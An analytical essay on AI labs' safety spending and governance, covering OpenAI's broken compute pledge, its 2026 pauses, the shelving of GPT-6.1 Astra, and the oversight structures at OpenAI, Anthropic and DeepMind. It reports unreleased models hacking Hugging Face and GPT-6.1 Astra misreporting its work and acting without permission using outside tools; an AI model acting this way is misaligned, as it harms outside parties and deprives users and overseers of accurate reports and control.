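In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. According to Fortune (2024), half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said it never received this. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and TheBlaze's *OpenAI created the 'Superalignment' team to help keep 'superintelligent' AI safe* lists its co-leader Jan Leike among those who left.

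Even if OpenAI had kept it in full, the pledge would have been smaller than it sounds, because it promised a fifth of the computing capacity the company had at the time. Suppose that capacity was 100 units a year and doubled every year. The team would receive 20 units a year, or 80 over four years. OpenAI would use 1,500 units over the same period, so the team's share would be 5.3 per cent overall and 2.5 per cent in the final year.

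The pledge was pleasant to make, since it brought prestige, helped with recruitment and required little at the time. Keeping it would have meant repeatedly refusing computers to people who wanted them for products. Managers who mainly enjoyed the announcement would have made the pledge and then not kept it, and they might do the same at a company without rivals.

But managers who cared about the research might also have broken the promise if they feared falling behind, since OpenAI was already competing hard for customers. They might have handed over the computers if competition had been weaker. The episode fits both accounts, and the main evidence for it comes from unnamed sources. It is a good reason to measure safety effort only by what teams receive and not by pledges.

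### OpenAI's pauses in August 2026

OpenAI's more recent decisions provide better evidence, because some of them slowed its work immediately. In the summer of 2026, unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then found it could not rule out that Astra, a different model it was preparing, had "critical" hacking abilities. In August it announced it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and kept many other Astra experiments paused until they met stricter security rules.

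OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of inference, the computing a model uses when it runs. It estimated that the monitoring would use computing equal to roughly 20 per cent of the inference it monitored. That percentage applies to a smaller total than the one in the 2023 pledge. If the monitored inference were a quarter of a company's computing, monitoring would add 5 per cent to the whole. Still, this computing went to a routine duty that brings little prestige, and the amount needed grows as the company uses its models more.

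These decisions look like costly restraint. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research, though it is the only source for this and gave no dollar figure. It had other reasons to act. A developer whose models break into other companies risks lawsuits and may lose customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's own safety framework required it to slow development of a model with such abilities until it had suitable safeguards.

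The timing of OpenAI's decision to widen its monitoring fits the idea that safety work is a duty managers avoid. Before the hack, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring only after an accident. A careful company might also do this on learning of a new risk, so the explanation depends on whether the cost of wider monitoring had put managers off earlier.

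Government pressure may have mattered too. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release an earlier model, GPT-5.6, in stages, with approval customer by customer. OpenAI's managers therefore had reason to expect officials to take an interest in a model that might be better at hacking. They launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about a month after announcing the slowdown.

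### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. Zeff called the decision a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety.

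A manager trying to avoid an argument with the people who built GPT-6.1 Astra would not have cancelled it, especially as it was a more capable model. The cost of this restraint was probably modest, despite appearances. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that OpenAI had launched three other models that month, so customers already had something new. Mowshowitz reported that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

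OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. A company that lets an AI system use its email and files will not want one that lies about what it did there. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its 200-dollar-a-month plan because Astra was using so much capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a product that would attract more of them.

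Outside pressure was also building. Former researchers had published warnings, employees had resigned, and Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) linked the delay to a wider push within the industry to slow down until safety measures caught up.

The decision shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a release under heavy competition, which counts against the idea that competition always overrides safety. It is much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers would do under less pressure. A decision to shelve a popular model because of a danger only to people other than its customers would be far better evidence that managers value safety for its own sake.

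### What employees expect

Some employees doubt that their managers would pass that test. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew the possible consequences of a release said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

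These employees know the models and the executives better than outsiders do. But the most worried employees may also be the most willing to talk to a reporter, and their fear is a prediction rather than a record of what executives have done. If they are right, safety at these companies depends partly on pressure from staff. That pressure works because researchers are scarce and can leave for a rival. Without rivals, unhappy researchers would have fewer places to go, and managers could ignore them more easily.

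The companies disputed that they put profit first. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was expensive, and that it had delayed pre-training, the first main stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. That delay is a good example of a company holding back at its own expense to carry out a routine duty, though the strength of this evidence depends on how long the delay lasted and how much it cost Anthropic.

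Mills also describes a debate about keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but a company with no close rival would give up little. It could use the model for its own research, sell products based on the results and avoid a public argument about release, all without testing the model more thoroughly. Anthropic itself warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that hacked Hugging Face were unreleased.

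### Ratings and budgets

Outsiders often compare developers using ratings, the best known of which is the AI Safety Index. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, and grades companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness. Its reviewers rely largely on public documents and companies' survey answers, so a good grade may reflect how well a company describes its safety work rather than how carefully it does that work.

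Ratings can also change what companies do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument implies that a company that wants a better grade will put more effort into whatever reviewers can see. This helps if the visible tasks are useful, or if publishing a test result requires running the test. It does harm if staff write a policy when they would otherwise have been fixing a security fault. Because ratings put outside pressure on companies, a high grade is weak evidence that managers enjoy safety work.

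The share of a company's staff, papers or computing devoted to safety has similar problems. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, of whom 100 work on safety. If it moves 50 security engineers into the safety department, the share rises from 10 to 15 per cent without any change in the work. Counting papers favours publishable research and leaves out almost all routine testing. Computing is harder to relabel, but different tasks need very different amounts of it, and a review of who can access a model may need almost none.

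OpenAI's monitoring estimate is more useful than most such figures because it concerns a specific task, and outsiders could ask whether the company carried it out on every run it promised to cover. But a fall in the percentage might be good news, because engineers could have found a way to detect the same problems with half the computing, leaving the models just as safe.

### Safety that customers will pay for

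Much safety work also makes products better, which is a serious objection to treating it as either a duty managers avoid or a cause they like to fund. Users want an AI system that tells the truth, stays within its instructions and keeps their data private. Training a model not to cheat on its tasks makes it more useful as well as less dangerous. A company facing strong competition therefore has good reason to do this work, and its managers don't need slack to pay for it.

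The strength of the objection depends on who would suffer the harm. Suppose a repair costs a developer $6 million and prevents $10 million of harm. If $8 million of that harm would fall on customers who notice it and would pay to avoid it, the repair is profitable. If $8 million would fall on strangers, the repair saves the company at most $2 million, so it loses at least $4 million overall unless a court or regulator would make it pay for the harm to strangers. GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty would have hurt its own users, while its hacking abilities could also have hurt many people who had never used it.

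Customers also can't reward work they know nothing about. Commercial interest is therefore a reliable motive for safety that users experience directly, but a poor one for preventing rare disasters or keeping models secure before release.

Managerial slack could reduce even profitable safety work, as Zhang's study of workplace injuries suggests. When safety work is profitable, more competition or a more watchful owner will probably increase it, and shelter from competition can easily make it worse.

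### Telling the motives apart

We might infer a manager's motives from a pattern of decisions, though rarely from just one. The table gives predictions for managers who avoid routine safety work, managers who care about preventing harm, and managers who do only what is profitable.

| What happens | Managers who avoid routine work | Managers who care about preventing harm | Managers who do only what pays |
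|---|---|---|---|
| Money or computing runs short | Cut testing and follow-up, keep the famous research team | Cut other things first, then the least useful safety work | Cut whatever customers won't notice |
| A close rival falls behind | Take longer to fix known problems | Test for longer and delay more releases | Do less of the safety work that had won customers |
| A profitable model endangers only outsiders | Release it, or leave it on the shelf if a launch is too much trouble | Hold it back and keep working on the danger | Release it unless the law makes them pay for the harm |
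| Nobody outside will find out what they did | Do much less | Do about the same | Do it only if it still saves money |

Cuts can show what managers value because they force a choice between tasks. But a sharp loss of income also puts managers under more pressure, so a cut to a research team may mean that they can no longer afford work they value. What they protected, and whether they resumed the research when income recovered, can help show how much they valued it.

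OpenAI provided one small example in August 2026. Its new security rules prevented it from restarting all its paused work at once, and it gave priority to moving safety and alignment research into the new environments. Managers who cared about safety would do this, but it may also have been the quickest way back to building a more capable model, because OpenAI wanted more evidence that its models would behave well before it began its largest training run. The work OpenAI put first once that run had started would be better evidence of its managers' motives.

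## Do a lab's mission and governance change how it would spend a rent?

A developer with a public mission may attract people who care about safety, and its rules may let outsiders replace managers who neglect it. But a mission can give managers a respectable excuse for spending money however they like. OpenAI and Anthropic both have legal missions, and their records give some idea of which effect is stronger.

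### Working for a cause

Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), model organisations such as schools and hospitals, where many people care about the work as well as the pay. The employer can't see how hard anyone works, so it pays a bonus if a project succeeds. When a worker has no attractive offers elsewhere, the best bonus is

½ × (what success is worth to the employer − what it is worth to the worker)

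or nothing, if the worker cares more than the employer does. Suppose success is worth 60 to the employer, and each unit of reward, whether money or satisfaction, raises the chance of success by 1 percentage point.

| Worker | Value the worker places on success | Bonus | Chance of success | Chance without a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | 0 | 30 | 30% | 0% |
| Prefers a different mission | 10 | 25 | 35% | 10% |
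| Shares the employer's mission | 30 | 15 | 45% | 30% |

A sheltered firm may stop rewarding results, as in the last column. People who work only for money then stop trying, while people who share the mission keep up most of their effort.

When workers have attractive offers elsewhere, as AI researchers do, the model implies that those offers determine how hard they work, and a shared mission only lets the employer pay them less. A mission would therefore increase effort mainly once competition for staff eased.

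People work hard at different things depending on how they understand the mission. OpenAI's is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, benefits all of humanity. One researcher may take this as a reason to cure diseases sooner, and another as a reason to delay a dangerous model. Besley and Ghatak also warn that organisations whose staff all share a mission tend to resist change, so a lab where everyone believes in one approach to safety may be slow to drop it.

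### Jensen's objection

Jensen (2001) argued in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* that nobody can maximise two things at once. If managers must serve investors, staff, customers and the public without being told how to trade one group's interests against another's, they can defend almost any decision. Jensen suspected this was partly why managers liked stakeholder theory.

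Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer 100 million dollars and lower the chance of a serious accident by 1 percentage point. If the board counts such an accident as a loss of 20 billion dollars, the delay is worth 200 million and the chief executive should order it. If the board has only asked for "responsible progress", the chief executive can defend either choice, and the board can't tell whether the decision came from good judgement or a wish to avoid difficult work.

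Freeman, Wicks and Parmar (2004), in *Stakeholder Theory and "The Corporate Objective Revisited"*, defended the stakeholder approach that Jensen attacked. They argued that values are part of business anyway, and that managers should say openly what value they create. Such a statement helps only if it is precise enough for someone to check.

Jensen's own remedy, maximising the firm's market value, suits a sheltered AI developer badly. He argued that it serves society when there is no monopoly and no harm to outsiders, but such a developer could have monopoly power and harm outsiders. His point about accountability still holds. Managers should direct slack towards safety if they share the lab's mission and someone can notice when they neglect it. If neither is true, they are more likely to use the mission as an excuse.

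### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's business. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), this form lets directors pursue shareholders' financial interests together with the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Delaware's statute requires directors to balance the three but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years.

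Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance. Together they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, if that is less. Zinner gives Anthropic's closing price on 20 November as $88.91, so about 22,500 shares would have been enough. A member of the public harmed by a model may still be able to sue over the injury itself.

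Even a shareholder who sued would probably lose, because the law protects directors who make an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. The form therefore lets directors put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. It protects a careful board and a lax one about equally, as Jensen would have expected.

### The week OpenAI's board used its power

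In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts how the board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, accusing him of not being "consistently candid". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and investors pressed for Altman's return. He was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

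A later independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust between him and the board, not to concerns about safety or the pace of development. The crisis was therefore not a clean test of safety against profit, though it is often cited as proof that a mission cannot restrain a valuable company.

It does show that a board's legal power is of little use if the staff can leave together. The employees' motives are hard to separate. They may have believed that Altman served the mission better than the board did, and Besley and Ghatak's model predicts that a change of direction is disruptive in an organisation whose staff share its leader's views. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly 86 billion dollars.

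The staff's threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Weaker competition would make such threats less credible. This would strengthen a careful board, but it would also strengthen a careless one against employees who wanted more caution.

### The end of the profit caps

When OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, so the caps reserved the very largest rents for the mission. If an investor put in $1 billion and the stake grew to $300 billion, the investor would keep $100 billion and the nonprofit would get $200 billion.

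The caps made it harder to raise money. According to *The OpenAI governance transition*, they seemed to make investors nervous, and part of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in 2025 depended on OpenAI changing its structure. OpenAI completed this recapitalisation in October of that year. Investors now hold ordinary uncapped shares, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company. The Foundation will receive more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*.

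The Foundation's stake gives it about 26 cents of each extra dollar of the company's value, even if no investor would ever have reached a cap. But it gets a much smaller part of an enormous success than it would have under the caps, so the public may have lost most if OpenAI ends up with the largest rent.

As Alchian and Kessel's argument predicts, the caps would also have left investors with no financial reason to object to waste once they had reached their limit. Only the nonprofit would still have had one. Uncapped investors have more reason to watch costs, but also more reason to resist an expensive delay.

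Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins. He argued that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 had already removed the caps (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*). In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal (Miami Herald).

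### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there, allowed the recapitalisation on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out California's version. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission or sell major assets.

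On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond what the law requires of a public benefit corporation, and it partly answers Jensen by giving directors a single goal. But people can still disagree about what the mission requires. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), written by advocates who opposed the restructuring, reports that OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security.

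A Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company must also give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. On paper, a determined board could use this right to make the company fund close oversight.

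The main obstacle is that the two boards have nearly the same members, so if the Foundation's directors demanded more from the company, most of them would be demanding it of themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that the directors largely defer to Altman. The conditions required that, within a year, a second director join the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, in serving only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who also joined the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

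OpenAI defends itself in *Built to benefit everyone* by saying that it has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". Kolter's testimony in Musk's case gives this some support. He said that the committee had formally asked for two releases to be delayed, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The details aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the delays were expensive.

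The critics' best evidence is the hack of Hugging Face. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity to a test of its models but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later. Its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning did not run on those tests. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. The committee can't restrain managers over problems it never hears about. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that it had its own staff.

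If OpenAI breaks the conditions, California's attorney general can take it to court in San Francisco. The company must publish a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The attorney general can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a change of control or mission. No similar provision funds experts to examine ordinary safety spending.

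### How the Foundation has spent its money

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

| Use of money | Amount | Share of the $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million | 0.02% |
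| Grants approved over eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| What a private foundation of this size would have to spend in a year | About $8.4 billion | 5% |
| Plans for AI resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead" | $25 billion | 15% |

By early December, the Foundation had paid out several hundred million of the $1 billion, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The 5 per cent rule doesn't apply to the Foundation because it is not legally a private foundation. But critics use the rule as a benchmark, and *$1 billion is not enough* argues that everyone should agree the Foundation is giving far too little. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, which makes it harder to justify saving the money.

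The Foundation can reply that it made its first full-time hires only in March, and that a charity that gives away billions in a hurry will waste much of the money. It may also have to sell shares to give more, since its wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares and rights to them. These are reasonable grounds for giving slowly for a year or two. After that, a large unspent endowment would look more like the reserves that nonprofit hospitals built up from their windfalls.

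Only some of the money goes to safety. The first large grants, totalling 100 million dollars, went to research on diseases such as Alzheimer's. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than 130 million dollars for a programme covering biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. He gave no separate figure for model safety. Another 50 million dollars went to 163 community organisations, which the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists.

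These are good causes, but they are also pleasant to fund. Not For Private Gain found that the Foundation had hired people to make grants and apparently nobody to help oversee the company. If so, the Foundation hired for work its leaders could announce before work that might bring them into conflict with OpenAI's managers. Managerial slack would lead to the same order of hiring, but so would a new organization's need to spend the money it has promised.

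The advocates also worry that the Foundation may pay for things the company would otherwise have funded. In June the Foundation became a founding partner of a programme to help American workers adapt to AI, while Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seemed to contribute company money. If the company would have given 20 million dollars and the Foundation gives it instead, the programme gains nothing and the company's investors save most of the 20 million.

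### Anthropic's trust

At Anthropic, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor investors can vote them out directly. In principle this is a better separation than OpenAI's, where nearly the same people sit on both boards.

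The trust has a board majority only if it fills its seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, listed six directors and one vacancy in late October. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the empty seat was one of the trust's, and the chief executive could break ties under the rules in force before the company's stock-market listing. The trust's three directors could therefore have lost a vote to the other three, led by the managers the trust is supposed to oversee. One of the five places on the trust itself was also vacant.

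Anthropic's staff also have a say over the trust. For one of the trust's four directors, a board committee can refuse a nomination, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and put the question to a vote of employees. This is a formal and much narrower version of the power that OpenAI's staff used in 2023. A vote could stop a reckless trust, but staff with valuable shares might also use it to protect a director who favoured growth.

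Critics object most to the secrecy. The trust's governing agreement isn't public, and loops presumes that it lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque, but adds that it can stop some company decisions. Defenders can point out that trustees with no shares lose nothing when the company delays a model, though this also means they lose nothing when it wastes money.

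No public dispute has yet tested whether the trustees would overrule the managers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put more pressure on the arrangement. The founders' majority of the general vote should relieve some of that pressure, but it does not give them control of the trust's board seats, so a trust that disagreed with them could still replace most of the board.

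### DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. The merged lab, Google DeepMind, has no outside trust or foundation above it. Its head, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to a board that Larry Page and Sergey Brin have the votes to elect.

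Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, so its directors serve shareholders. They can still delay a model for safety, since courts seldom question a decision that managers can link to the company's long-term interest. Alphabet therefore differs less from a public benefit corporation than one would expect from the names. But it has no legal safety mission that outsiders could enforce.

The best argument for this arrangement is that Alphabet has more to lose, since an accident could damage its search, advertising and cloud businesses. The profits from those businesses also mean that DeepMind need not rush out a model to impress investors. Jensen might add that Alphabet's managers at least have a single goal. The argument against the arrangement is that no one has a separate vote on behalf of safety when moving fast would serve that goal, and Alphabet already has the large, sheltered profits that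 make slack possible.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints directors | The Foundation | The trust (four) and the founders (three) | Shareholders elect Alphabet's board, and the founders have most votes |
| Who sees the spending | Directors, and the attorneys general in part | Directors, and the public through company accounts | Alphabet's managers and directors, and the public only in combined figures |
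| Who can enforce a safety mission | The Foundation, attorneys general and large shareholders | The trust and large shareholders | Nobody outside Alphabet |

Accounting rules don't require any of these companies to publish what they spend on safety.

### What could replace the pressure of competition?

If one developer no longer faced competition, something else would have to keep its managers from neglecting safety. A government or a founding document could require the developer to spend a fixed share of revenue on safety. If someone could enforce that requirement, it would prevent a repeat of OpenAI's broken promise of computing power. But it would control only the amount spent. Managers who can't use the money for anything else have little reason to spend it well, much like managers of utilities whose profits regulators capped.

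The amount a lab reports spending also depends on how it values what it gives. In September 2026, OpenAI promised 1 billion dollars to help protect essential services from cyberattacks, partly through AI tools and training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). If a company met a billion-dollar pledge entirely with tools, and valued them at 100 dollars for every 30 it spent supplying them, it would spend 300 million dollars.

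Companies may also promise less once promises become binding. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and sets penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation for breaking it. OpenAI takes in 1 million dollars in less than 11 minutes at its November 2026 revenue rate of about 50 billion dollars a year. OpenAI published a new framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain calls it a weaker version of the company's older, voluntary framework, because it omits the commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical capabilities and mostly covers models released to the public.

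Outside audits could replace the information that competition provides. In Farrell's model, a rival's results help owners because they show what a manager could have achieved. An auditor who inspected several developers could make the same comparison, for example by finding that one lab investigates alarms within an hour and another takes a week. The auditor would need access to internal models and records, and would have to face a penalty for leniency that was worse than losing a client.

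Tying managers' pay to safety is harder, because the worst accidents are rare. Suppose a manager gets a bonus of 1 million dollars in any year without a serious accident, and cutting corners raises the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent. Cutting corners then costs the manager an average of only 10,000 dollars a year. If the company instead holds a single million for ten years and pays it only if no serious accident has happened, cutting corners throughout costs the manager about 87,000 dollars on average. Delayed pay is better, but it also gives managers a strong reason to hide an accident, so the company needs auditors or whistleblowers as well.

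Legal liability makes the company pay for harm to strangers, which neither customers nor investors reliably do. But someone has to prove who caused the harm. If a test costs 10 million dollars and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of a 100-billion-dollar disaster, it saves the public 100 million on average. If courts would make the developer pay in only one such case out of twenty, the test saves the company 5 million, so the company will skip the test.

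Liability also falls on owners before managers. Even if courts always made the company pay, a chief executive who owns 0.1% of the shares would gain only $90,000 from running that test, and might give up that gain to avoid an argument. A founder with a large stake would have much more reason to run it.

Whistleblower protection costs little and suits a lab with a mission, since staff who care about safety are the most likely to report neglect. After the Hugging Face hack, one OpenAI employee admitted that related incidents "have been happening for a while". Outsiders could have used that information earlier. SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers, but a report helps only if someone is willing to act on it.

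*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen) proposes that every AI start-up should have a board committee on safety and security. OpenAI already has one, and its experience suggests that such a committee also needs full-time staff and a right to hear directly from employees and auditors. With that staff and access, the Foundation's committee could halt a release in response to a warning, and Anthropic's trust could replace directors who ignored one. At Alphabet, the same warning would go to the managers who had decided on the release, and above them to a board that two founders can replace.
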